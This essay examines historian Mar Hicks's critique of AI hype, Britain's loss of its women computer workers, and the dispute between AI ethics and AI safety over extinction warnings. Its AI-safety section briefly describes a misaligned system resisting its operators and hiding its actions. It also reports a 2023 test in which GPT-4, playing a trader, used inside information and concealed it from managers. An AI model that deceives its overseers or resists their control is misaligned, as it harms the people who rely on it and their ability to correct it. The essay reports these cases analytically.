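# Mar Hicks on AI hype and the dispute over existential risk

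## Who Mar Hicks is and what the dispute over AI risk is about

Mar Hicks is a historian of computing and an associate professor at the University of Virginia's School of Data Science. Hicks, who uses they/them pronouns, writes about labor, gender and power in the history of technology, and in recent years has used that history to criticize how companies sell artificial intelligence. This criticism bears on a wider dispute about AI risk. Some researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone and that preventing this should be a top global priority. Others think that such warnings draw attention away from the people whom AI systems, and the companies behind them, already harm. Hicks's work is useful to the second group, but Hicks does not usually write about extinction, so it takes some care to distinguish Hicks's claims from those of other critics.

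Before writing about computers, Hicks worked as a UNIX systems administrator (the person who keeps an organization's shared machines running) for Harvard's department of electrical engineering and computer science, according to their website. They had studied modern European history at Harvard, and later earned a doctorate in history at Duke and held a tenured post at the Illinois Institute of Technology before moving to Virginia in 2023. In *The Unexpected History of Computing with Mar Hicks*, an interview on The Good Robot podcast, Hicks says the administrator job taught them to look at large technical systems from the perspective of the people who have to keep them from failing.

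Hicks's first book, *Programmed Inequality* (2017), is a history of how Britain lost its early lead in computing by discarding the women who did much of the work. *Your Computer Is on Fire* (2021), which Hicks edited with Thomas Mullaney, Benjamin Peters and Kavita Philip, collects essays on what has gone wrong with high-tech infrastructure and how people might begin to repair it. According to Hicks's profile page at the University of Virginia, both books share the theme that revolutionary promises about technology often hide "regressive ideals". In 2024 Hicks published an essay on AI hype with David Gray Widder, now of the University of Texas at Austin, and organized a conference called "Rethinking the Inevitability of AI" with the historian Erik Linstrum.

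### Longtermism and existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Longtermism is the ethical view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. People who write about AI often conflate the two, partly because many people care about both.

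The longtermist argument has three premises: future people matter morally, there may be very many of them, and people alive today can affect whether they exist and how well they live. The argument depends mostly on the second and third premises. Most readers will grant the first in some form, since anyone who thinks it wrong to leave leaking nuclear waste for the people of the year 2500 already accepts it.

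In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate how many people could live in the future. Humanity has over 200,000 years left if it lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, and the Earth may stay habitable for about a billion years. Greaves and MacAskill then borrow six scenarios from another researcher. In the most modest, people stay on Earth for a million years at ten billion lives per century, for a total of 10^14 (a hundred trillion) lives. In the most extravagant, conscious computer programs spread across the Milky Way and the total is 10^45.

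Nobody knows which of these scenarios, if any, will happen, but the argument doesn't require knowing. It uses the *expected* number of future people, which is the sum of each possible number multiplied by its probability, and the largest possibilities dominate that sum. A 50 percent chance that there will be no future people only halves the total, while replacing the modest scenario with a 1 percent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by a hundred.

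To test the third premise, Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on the far future with handing out bednets against malaria, one of the best-documented ways of helping people now. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 of a life on average. In the most modest scenario, with 10^14 future lives, $100 spent on preventing extinction does as much expected good if it lowers the probability of extinction by 0.025 / 10^14, or 2.5 × 10^-16, which is about one part in four million billion. They argue that a society could beat this threshold many times over.

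This is also where the argument looks weakest. No one can measure a change in probability that small, and a reader may reasonably distrust any reasoning in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs a life that a bednet would save this year. Greaves and MacAskill call most of their simplifying assumptions inessential, but concede that the one about very small probabilities may be essential.

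The calculation is meant to support *strong* longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in many decisions. Greaves and MacAskill define it precisely as the claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The "far future" here is everything after some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years from now. In his popular book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill promotes plain longtermism, the much weaker view that the far future is one key priority among others.

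The difference between plain and strong longtermism matters for the dispute over AI. If a faulty algorithm has just cut someone off from welfare payments, a plain longtermist can put that person's claim first without contradiction. A strong longtermist deciding where society's next million dollars should go will usually have to put it second. Greaves and MacAskill add that their claim is only comparative, and they do not think the good people can do in the near future is small in absolute terms.

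Fear of an AI catastrophe, however, requires none of this. If an AI system might kill everyone within ten years, the people in danger are already alive. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future lives. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, himself a longtermist, makes the same point in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He still thinks the longtermist argument for work on AI risk is valid, but he has lost his enthusiasm for using it in public. He thinks it is a roundabout way of telling people that they and their families may die, and that it may leave them with the impression that the matter can wait. He would also stop calling AI takeover a "long-term" problem. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast put the midpoint of its estimates for transformative AI about three decades away, but by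 2024 many forecasts put it less than ten years away.

People can also care about the long term without being longtermists. AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on AI's present and near-future effects, argues in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that society should consider long-term risks as well. But it finds gaps in longtermism as a guide to the politics of AI and objects to how much of the debate superintelligence takes up. So a person's view of longtermism doesn't reliably show whether they worry about AI, and criticizing the philosophy doesn't by itself answer that worry.

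### AI ethics and AI safety

The dispute involves two research communities, "AI ethics" and "AI safety", which outsiders easily confuse. Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing, once thought the two terms were nearly synonymous. He then took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI, and in November 2022 he told an audience that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, who retells the story, thinks Aaronson exaggerated, though less than one would wish.

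The AI ethics community mainly studies the harms of AI systems in use. Häggström lists among its topics biased systems and their effect on social justice, deepfakes and their threat to democracy, intellectual property, privacy, and the energy used to train and run the systems. The AI safety community mainly studies how to keep highly capable AI under human control and prevent catastrophe. Häggström calls the difference mostly one of emphasis and says the two overlap considerably, above all in research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He has taught AI ethics and sat on committees, but says his "true heart" is in safety.

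The central worry in AI safety is misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. The case for taking it seriously, as Häggström outlines it, is that people can build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world, that they can do so fairly soon, and that such a machine may end up with goals that leave no room for human welfare unless its makers take great care. Even a very capable system with a harmless-sounding goal and no hatred of anyone could have reason to resist its operators and hide what it is doing, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls more resources.

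People first made much of this argument before the machines it describes existed, so AI safety researchers reason from premises about goals and intelligence, forecast when certain abilities will arrive, and test current models for early signs of trouble. In a 2023 experiment that Häggström cites, researchers had GPT-4 play a stock trader under pressure to make money. It traded on inside information and then hid this from its managers.

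Work in AI ethics can start from systems already in use and the people who have to live with the results. Some of it is as quantitative as anything in AI safety, such as measuring how often a facial recognition system misidentifies people of different skin colors. But much of it is historical and critical. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Emily Bender, a linguist whose work Hicks cites, examines the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, for which John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence". She argues that it was a marketing term from the start: McCarthy and his colleagues needed one name for a set of unrelated problems that would appeal to a funder and set them apart from the rival field of cybernetics. A safety researcher could accept all of this history and still ask what the systems sold under that name will be able to do in five years. Each side tends to find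 the other's evidence irrelevant, which seems to me a difference of method as much as a moral one.

The two communities differ in funding as well as in method and moral outlook. Many AI safety researchers come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and some very rich people have funded the study of existential risk. *Elites Against Extinction*, a hostile essay published in the Los Angeles Review of Books in about 2021, names two of them. Elon Musk sat on the advisory boards of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, and gave millions to each. Open Philanthropy, the charitable organization of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, pledged over $15 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. AI companies also pay for safety research, as OpenAI did with Aaronson.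 Hicks's 2024 conference had more modest backing. The UVA School of Data Science's *Q&A* on the conference lists the university's Environmental Institute, its history department and the school's Office of Equity and Inclusion as sponsors. One conference cannot represent a whole field, but the contrast helps explain why some critics see extinction research as a cause of the rich.

### The two statements of 2023

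The ill feeling Aaronson described became a public fight the following spring. On March 22, 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was the best-known scientist to sign it, and by Häggström's count more than 33,000 other people signed.

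Two months later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement, according to the magazine Noema. It read, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, headed the list of more than 500 signatories, which included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

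Those last three names did much to shape the reaction. The March letter's demand would have required a sacrifice from the leading companies, but the May statement demanded nothing of anyone in particular. The executives who signed it could go back to building the technology they had just compared to nuclear war. Häggström, who sympathizes with the statement, grants that these companies give "at least lip service" to safety while racing ahead.

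Critics responded at once, with different objections. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists, dismissed existential risk from AI as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a milder objection in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the statement was released. They allowed that recent progress might have raised the chance of a rogue AI wiping out humanity, but denied that this was as urgent as the harm AI was already doing. Their objection, unlike Whittaker's, could hold even if the danger is real, at least while it remains some way off, because it is about which problems to deal with first. The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms came out of these replies and has dominated the dispute since.

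### Where Hicks stands

Hicks writes about the subjects of AI ethics. In *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* (2024), Widder and Hicks are concerned about carbon emissions, pressure on workers and the spread of unreliable information, most of which match items on Häggström's list of ethics topics. The essay mentions neither extinction nor longtermism. Hicks also didn't bring up either subject in October 2023, less than five months after the extinction statement, when an interviewer for the UVA School of Data Science's *Q&A* (2023) asked about the lessons of computing history. Hicks talked about text generators that are inaccurate and biased, exploit other people's copyrighted work and use a great deal of energy and water, and about chief executives who hope to replace workers with them.

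Hicks's university profile lists historical and qualitative analysis among their specialties, and they are not a machine-learning researcher. In the same interview, they resisted the idea that this places them outside "real" data science. They argued that a discipline that wants to take on problems from the whole of society must include people who study historical and social context. That seems right about who belongs in a school of data science, but Hicks still has much more to say about who gains when a company calls its product inevitable than about whether a machine more capable than its makers would obey them.

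## Hicks's historical case against faith in new technology

Much of Hicks's distrust of the promises now made for AI comes from studying how Britain treated the people who ran its early computers. In *Programmed Inequality*, Hicks argues that women did most of this work, that the government pushed them out once it saw how much power computers could give, and that the loss of their skills helped ruin the country's computer industry.

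### How Britain lost its computer workers

In 1943 Britain led the world in electronic computing. Hicks recounts in *Sexism Is a Feature, Not a Bug*, a chapter of *Your Computer Is on Fire*, that Britain's Colossus code-breaking machines were in use while the best American equivalents were still being tested. Women assembled, operated and programmed the Colossus machines, and the absence of men at the front was only part of the reason. Before "computer" meant a machine, it was the job title of a person who solved equations with pen and paper or a desktop accounting machine, almost always a young woman. Managers considered the work similar to factory work and kept assigning it to women after the war.

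The Civil Service, the country's largest computer user, put these women in a separate class of jobs called the Machine Grades. In a review of *Programmed Inequality*, Gilbey (2017) reports that the 1953 pay scale for senior machine operators was £460 to £570 a year for men and £385 to £460 for women with the same skills and duties, so a woman's pay could rise only to the men's minimum.

In 1955 the government began to phase in equal pay, but only where men and women had the same job titles, and it explicitly excluded the Machine Grades. The Treasury reasoned that so few men did this work that the women's low pay had become the market rate. The reform did nothing for the 54 percent of women civil servants who worked in all-female grades, according to a figure from Hicks's book quoted on the web page *Women Computers & Typists*.

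Two cases from the late 1950s show how closely pay followed gender. When a trans man in the Civil Service came out at work, his employer recognized him as a man and raised his pay at once. Managers advised a trans woman to hide or delay her transition so that her pay would not fall. Neither person's job or skill had changed, so the cases isolate the effect of gender unusually well for archival evidence.

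By then the government was changing its mind about computers. In 1959 a programmer at its main computer center spent a year training two men who had no computing experience, while also doing the programming, operating and testing. In *Britain's Sexist Campaign to Sell Computers*, Hicks quotes a description of her as having "a good brain and a special flair" for the work. At the end of the year her superiors made the two men managers and demoted her to their assistant.

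According to Hicks, the women were demoted because ministers had come to believe that computers could give them control over workers, industrial processes and even the shape of government, and few officials thought women should hold power over men. So the government created a new class of computer jobs with a path into management, and barred women from the old Machine Grades from applying.

The plan failed because ambitious young men saw computing as a backwater, and most of those the government trained at great expense left within a year for better jobs. Women who already had the skills could expect no promotion after about thirty, the age by which their managers wanted them to marry and leave. In the mid-1960s the staff shortage became bad enough that the government let some women into the new grades, though only those already in white-collar posts. By mid-1967 the shortage had eased slightly,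 and the old hiring practices returned.

Stephanie Shirley's career suggests that the shortage was artificial. Shirley worked at a government research station, where the men assigned to consider her promotion kept resigning from the committee to avoid promoting a woman. In 1962 she founded a software company, Freelance Programmers, and hired women other employers had discarded, letting them work from home. Potential clients ignored her letters until she signed them "Steve". Her staff wrote the software for Concorde's black box flight recorder with pencil and paper, then tested it on rented computers. The government and large companies were paying Shirley for the work of women they would not employ themselves.

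The government could not find enough workers, so it tried to reduce the number it needed. It wanted huge central mainframes that a small staff could run, and in the late 1960s it forced the remaining viable British manufacturers to merge into one company, International Computers Limited (ICL), to build them. ICL neglected its better-selling small machines to work on the mainframes. By the time it delivered the new line in the mid-1970s, customers had moved to smaller, more flexible systems, and the government no longer wanted mainframes either. Hicks describes the industry as "all but extinct" by 1974. That seems a little early, since ICL was still bringing out its new machines, and Gilbey puts the failure at the end of the decade. The Japanese company Fujitsu eventually bought what was left.

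### How far one national case generalizes

Hicks has stated the thesis with varying strength. In their doctoral dissertation, *Compiling Inequalities* (2009), they acknowledged several causes of the decline, including American competition and Britain's failure to create a global market for its machines, and called labor problems a critical and unrecognized factor. In the abstract of *When Winning Is Losing* (2018), they gave only one cause, writing that Britain "lost its lead by discarding its most plentiful supply of trained technologists: women".

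The dissertation's version is easier to defend. After the discrimination but before the collapse, the government bet on large mainframes just as the market turned away from them. A government with plenty of programmers could have made the same bet, and ICL might have survived the shortage of programmers if the mainframes had sold well.

American employers discriminated against women too. At IBM's headquarters in New York, managers had women work on the computers in the street window to make the machines look "easy to use". Yet IBM took over the British market. Hicks concedes that American hiring was not much fairer than Britain's, and that the US escaped Britain's fate mainly because it had a larger workforce and more wealth after the war. So a rich enough country can waste talent through discrimination for decades and still have a successful industry. According to its blurb, Hicks's Data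 & Society talk *Why Should We Care About the Failure of The British Computing Industry?* offers "lessons for all postindustrial superpowers", which are better taken as a warning than as a prediction.

Hicks's claim that people, rather than machines, decide who does the work and who is in charge applies more widely. British manufacturers sold computers to India partly in the hope of keeping influence over a former colony. Where they ran the installation themselves, they divided the jobs between men and women as they did in Britain. Indian companies that bought a British computer and installed it themselves more often mixed the sexes, and some gave the "feminized" job of punching data cards to men only. Since the same equipment was used under different hierarchies, it can't have required the British one.

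### "A feature, not a bug"

Programmers call an unintended error a bug and an intended function a feature. Removing a feature, unlike patching a bug, means changing what the system is for. When Hicks calls sexism a feature of British computing, they mean that officials could see the harm their hiring rules did but kept the rules because they excluded women from management as intended. Nobody in government wanted a labor shortage or the collapse of the industry, and Hicks titles the part of the chapter on this economic damage "A Bug After All".

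On The Good Robot, Hicks applied the phrase to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. Some people consider it a flaw that these apps weaken unions and have made it impossible for New York taxi drivers to earn a living. Hicks thinks the companies designed the apps to do this, so a patch will not help. Hicks had government files to support the British claim, but in the interview they do not cite any comparable record of what Uber's managers intended. If the managers merely tolerated a profitable side effect, though, they would have no more reason to fix it than if they had intended it.

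Hicks's example of facial recognition applies whatever anyone's intentions are. Early systems often misidentified Black people, and Hicks agrees that greater accuracy matters because it makes false arrests less likely. But a more accurate system also gives the police a surveillance tool that works on everyone. Removing the bias does not answer an objection to the surveillance itself, and may make that objection more urgent. Hicks concludes that people sometimes need to "put the brakes on" a system instead of repairing it, especially when those it will be used on have had no say.

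### From computers to AI

Hicks made some of these points about technology before ChatGPT existed. In March 2021, on Radical AI's *Your Computer Is on Fire with Mar Hicks and Kavita Philip*, Hicks said that new infrastructures, from sewage systems onward, are in effect "beta tested on whole populations". On The Good Robot, in about early 2023, Hicks said that companies were releasing unfinished products as though they were ready, and that much technology is deployed "to test things on an unsuspecting public".

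In October 2023 Hicks told the UVA School of Data Science that people who know little history are more likely to accept marketing that presents a new technology "almost like a secular savior", and that this has been especially true of AI. Hicks also said that executives hope to replace workers in order to keep power, not really for efficiency. The British government did put power before efficiency when it replaced trained staff with untrained ones, and it suffered as a result. Hicks offers no such evidence about the executives of 2023, and a smaller wage bill would be a sufficient motive. Cost mattered in the British case too. In 1965 the chief accountant of England's largest paper bag manufacturer was urging managers to hire women as clerks because they were cheaper.

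Hicks attacks the word "inevitable" more often than any other. In their 2024 essay, Widder and Hicks describe how a company can make its product seem inevitable. In their account, the company persuades customers to reorganize their work around the product early on, often before it works well. By the time customers notice its faults, it is hard to remove, so even a poor product can become permanent. IBM did this when it redesigned offices to suit its computers. Railways, cars and electricity also needed large investments in tracks, roads and grids before they could dominate, and they look inevitable only in retrospect.

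The 2024 conference that Hicks organized with Linstrum took up the same theme. Hicks told the UVA School of Data Science that in 2023 the companies, school districts and university administrators had pressed teachers to start using generative AI without a necessary conversation. Meanwhile technology companies were using far more energy and missing or abandoning their climate goals, and the carbon stays in the air even if their products fail. Widder and Hicks give the example of Microsoft, which had planned to be carbon negative by 2030 but emitted 30 percent more in 2023 than in 2020. They also report that plans to close coal power plants in the United States had slowed by 40 percent, with politicians and lobbyists citing the need to win an "AI war".

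Fast Company's interview *Historian Mar Hicks on why nothing about AI is inevitable* (August 2025) is about deskilling, the reorganization of a job so that it needs less skill. In the introduction, the journalist describes the hype about AI and work as marketing that ends up deskilling jobs, which drives out knowledgeable workers and leaves "brittle infrastructure" behind. Hicks had made a similar argument on Radical AI in 2021, saying that when a skill becomes common, employers pay less for it and can more easily replace workers who try to unionize. Widder and Hicks add that even an empty threat of replacement may be enough to hold wages down.

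British computing is an awkward precedent for AI replacing workers. Hicks points out that automation usually turns a job into low-status women's work, whereas computing went from low-status women's work to higher-status men's work. Managers also replaced the women of the Machine Grades with men who could not yet do the job, rather than with machines. The nearest modern parallel is a company that lays off experienced staff because it believes in software that isn't ready. If the software is ready, the parallel no longer holds because the work still gets done, though the staff still lose their jobs.

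### What Hicks would do about it

Hicks wants laws and an agency to enforce them, because they don't trust companies to restrain themselves. On The Good Robot, Hicks said that lawsuits can work, but slowly. They expected more from the European Union than from the United States, where the companies' lobbyists are very effective. Hicks also wants to change what makes money, because venture capital has rewarded products released too early with little concern for the public good. Workers, consumers and local communities can make harmful products less profitable by organizing.

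British history gives some support to faith in labor. When the staff who typed in data for a new tax system went on strike, the project stopped and senior officials scrambled to respond. As a government depends more on its computers, the people who run them gain power, at least for as long as it needs those people.

The 2021 chapter goes further and calls for "breaking up the systems in place", and in the Radical AI interview Hicks also wanted to break up the largest companies. Hicks would stop some systems altogether. Widder and Hicks think public criticism can occasionally lead people to reject a technology if it comes before the technology is entrenched. Hicks admits all this will be "a very heavy lift".

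### The charge of hype in 2026

Hicks's comments on the AI market have aged badly. Around early 2023, Hicks thought falling technology stocks might mean the "gravy train" was ending. In 2024, Widder and Hicks wrote that the generative AI bubble was slowly deflating, citing the venture capital firm Sequoia, which had asked where the revenue was. They argued that language models often failed to automate the work executives said they would, and in many cases made employees less productive. They added that the models' confident but false answers had no clear fix, because the models work by probability.

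At least some AI companies have since brought in substantial revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). It still made an operating loss, so it is still unclear whether the spending will pay off.

The evidence on ability is harder to reconcile with the essay. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that OpenAI released the manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, in October 2026. They contained solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over an error. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent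 on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. A model with that score can still do a great deal of paid work, even though it fails about half the test.

Some of the criticism still holds. In a test that NPR described in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), 14 percent of seven chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. But language models have done difficult and valuable work despite being probabilistic, and anyone who used the 2024 essay to predict their abilities two years later would have greatly underestimated them. Widder and Hicks wrote that talk of AI as unstoppable was never a statement of fact about even its "likely future utility". They may be right about why people said it, but a sales motive doesn't make a claim false, though it is a reason to check it.

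Hicks often claims both that a product is oversold and that it serves the powerful, but the second claim can be true when the first is false. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists made a similar distinction in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, which they said harms mathematics.

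Hicks's own history follows the same pattern. Colossus worked, and the computers that came after it mattered so much to the British state that officials no longer wanted women in charge of them. *Programmed Inequality* is about a powerful technology and the people who took control of it, so its argument gets stronger as AI improves. Hicks's claim about a bubble rests on other precedents, such as virtual reality headsets and IBM's disappointing Watson system for health care, and these now look like the wrong ones.

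### What follows for extinction warnings

Hicks doesn't mention extinction or longtermism in the two podcast interviews either, but some of Hicks's premises are relevant to existential risk. If technology companies exaggerate what their products will do, then a chief executive who says that the product might end humanity may also be exaggerating, and thereby advertising its power. Critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru have made that connection explicitly. In Hicks's case, it is an inference that also requires the premise that frightening people helps to sell AI. It also has little bearing on scientists who have nothing to sell.

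"A feature, not a bug" draws attention to harms that somebody wanted, or at least profits from, so it does not settle the matter either. Misalignment would be a bug, since nobody intends it, and it could hurt the powerful along with everyone else. Hicks's history includes an accident of this kind, in which British officials destroyed an industry they were trying to save, but it gives no way to estimate how likely one is with AI.

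One example that Hicks likes even supports people who give warnings. At the 2024 conference, Zachary Loeb, a historian at Purdue University, spoke about Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on January 1, 2000. Hicks, describing the talk to the UVA School of Data Science, said that little went wrong because many programmers had spent the late 1990s fixing the problem. Many people now remember Y2K as a false alarm. Hicks said historians find it frustrating to hear that such things work out in the end, because they do so only if somebody fixes them. An AI safety researcher could say the same, though the Y2K programmers knew what the fault was and when it would occur.

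## The argument that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender published one of the bluntest versions of the distraction argument in August 2023, less than three months after the extinction statement. Hanna, a sociologist, is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. In their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender argue that the real threat of AI is what it already does to people. Their examples include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, routine discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that subjects workers to wage theft. The magazine printed the article under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

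Several of the examples concern the work behind AI. Contractors do repetitive and often traumatic labeling to keep chatbots from producing the most toxic material. Employers lay off people in stable jobs and rehire them at lower pay to correct the software's output, which is the kind of deskilling Hicks describes.

Hanna and Bender also argue that the distraction starts with companies publishing research that outsiders cannot check. In their account, "AI doomers" then cite this research as evidence that the machines are becoming powerful, and regulators end up studying imaginary scenarios. For instance, OpenAI said GPT-4 could solve problems not in its training data, but outsiders could not test this because OpenAI would not describe the data.

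The complaint about secrecy was fair. But Hanna and Bender also wrote that language models cannot reason, and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls. A toy that picks stock answers at random could not have written the mathematical proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026, so their grounds for calling the danger imaginary are much weaker than they were in 2023. Their list of harms is as strong as ever, because a model's ability to prove theorems does not reduce harms such as wrongful arrests, which involve other programs.

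A better version of the argument holds even if the danger is real. Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories of the extinction statement expected runaway AI to require a major scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Present harms, by contrast, are certain, and governments can start reducing them now. This would also give governments practice in regulating AI companies. If a government can't hold a company accountable for a discriminatory product, there is little reason to trust it to do so for a far more dangerous one.

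In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, AlgorithmWatch researchers Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) add that human rights violations can erode democracy, and that societies may then fail to cooperate against existential threats. They think longtermists may neglect this route to catastrophe because it is hard to model, though they admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research. On this view, even someone who mainly fears extinction should want much more work on present harms. The argument is persuasive if dangerous systems are decades away, but less so if they are a few years away, because strong institutions take a long time to build.

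### Four claims behind the word "distraction"

People who call extinction warnings a distraction may mean that the warnings take up limited public attention, that money and talent go to speculative work, that the warnings make AI products seem powerful, or that companies use distant dangers to shape or avoid regulation. Critics often make several of these claims at once, but each needs its own evidence.

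Extinction warnings draw attention from present harms only if attention to AI is more or less fixed, so that time spent on extinction is taken from problems such as wrongful arrests rather than from unrelated subjects such as tax policy. In the May podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) discuss a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held on the existential threat of AI. Hanna complains that Sanders mentioned data centers and labor only in asides. Bender disputes Sanders's complaint that the Senate ignores existential risk, since Senator Chuck Schumer had given it one of his nine AI Insight Forums, which left eight for other subjects. Their guest Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, recalls a press conference a few weeks earlier at which Sanders appeared with leaders of nurses', teachers',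 flight attendants' and auto workers' unions. Apart from a few remarks about doom, she thought he was "really on point". Sanders is only one example, but he seems to have found time for both extinction and present harms.

Among the critics, Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, reports that groups affiliated with effective altruism direct over $400 million a year, though that covers all their causes, not just AI. Gebru has said that she largely ignored effective altruists until their money seemed to be driving the field of AI.

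These sums are a loss to people harmed by today's AI only if the donors would otherwise have spent them on those people. A donor whose main aim is to prevent extinction might well fund work on pandemics or nuclear war instead. The claim is more plausible about talent, because a researcher who can test a model for signs of rebellion can usually also test it for manipulating its users. Loi and colleagues say that such manipulation can be neglected when existential-risk research takes up much of the funding for work on misalignment.

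The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes a careful version of the claim about advertising. In a 2025 analysis, it argues that the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's, keeps investors paying for ever more computing power. It argues that warnings of extinction have a similar effect because they also portray AI as all-powerful. It compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes more people notice it. This claim is about the effects of the warnings, so it can be true even if everyone who gives them is sincere.

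The claim holds only if investors and customers take a warning as evidence that the systems are powerful, and if this attracts more money than fear drives away. The institute does not measure either effect. It also calls the systems flawed and cites a survey in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That survey dates from early 2025, before the mathematical results of 2026.

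The claim about regulation requires that companies prefer rules about distant dangers and that officials accept these instead of other rules, not alongside them. Hanna and Bender point to what they call the "toothless" voluntary commitments that AI executives made in the summer of 2023, when they met President Biden. Lazar and colleagues feared instead that the executives were asking for regulation that would entrench their own companies. They compared the executives to people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

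Loi and colleagues argue that AI companies lose nothing in the near term by worrying about superintelligence. The companies keep their profits if it stays under control, and profits won't matter if it causes human extinction. This explains why executives would sign the May 2023 statement, but not why they would accept the pause demanded in the March letter.

Loi and colleagues also report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led Schumer's forums. This is evidence of influence in Washington, but it shows only access, not that any rule about discrimination or wages failed because of it. Maréchal says that effective altruists are now putting money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. But she also says that they are fighting with the "tech right", and that technology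 billionaires backed Donald Trump over the prospect of fairly modest regulation under Biden. The billionaires would have had less reason to back him if talk of extinction had been protecting the companies from regulation.

### The TESCREAL thesis and its critics

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the interest in AGI to a set of ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human abilities. Extropians and cosmists want people to settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism here refers to a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose members try to reason and make decisions better.

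In an April 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share roots in eugenics and use AGI to make utopian promises. Gebru has said that the acronym began as a convenience, because they kept having to explain which figure in AI believed what. If Gebru and Torres are right, the donors fund AGI and work on its dangers because they share a picture of the future in which people alive today matter relatively little.

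Some of the history behind this is sound. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026), in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, credits Nick Bostrom with the first formulation of longtermism. As a graduate student, Bostrom joined the Extropians' email list. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. *Noticing the skulls longtermism edition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers the charge that longtermism has racist roots by tracing it instead to Peter Singer's practical ethics and work on global health. Longtermism can have both origins, and neither helps determine whether people could lose control of an AI system.

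In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan objects that the TESCREAL label lumps together people who disagree about the most important question. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects the technology to wipe out humanity, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that delaying it will cause deaths.

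Brennan grants that the term has some use. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. An outsider might miss these shared assumptions, which are like the support for elections and free speech that two American parties take for granted while agreeing on little else. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Gebru herself has said that not everyone under the label fits exactly into one of the ideologies. If the label only means that people belong to the same social circles, it isn't evidence of what any one of them believes or why they gave money.

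Brennan replies to the charge that longtermists would sacrifice the living by saying that large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between charities for people alive now and charities for future people. This answers a claim about what funders do, but it is a weaker answer to Loi and colleagues, who argue that the longtermist method of calculation can't treat present harms as comparably important. They define longtermism as the view that far-future effects should *dominate* decisions, which is strong longtermism. Their point is a good one against that view, but longtermists who don't think far-future effects should dominate can escape it.

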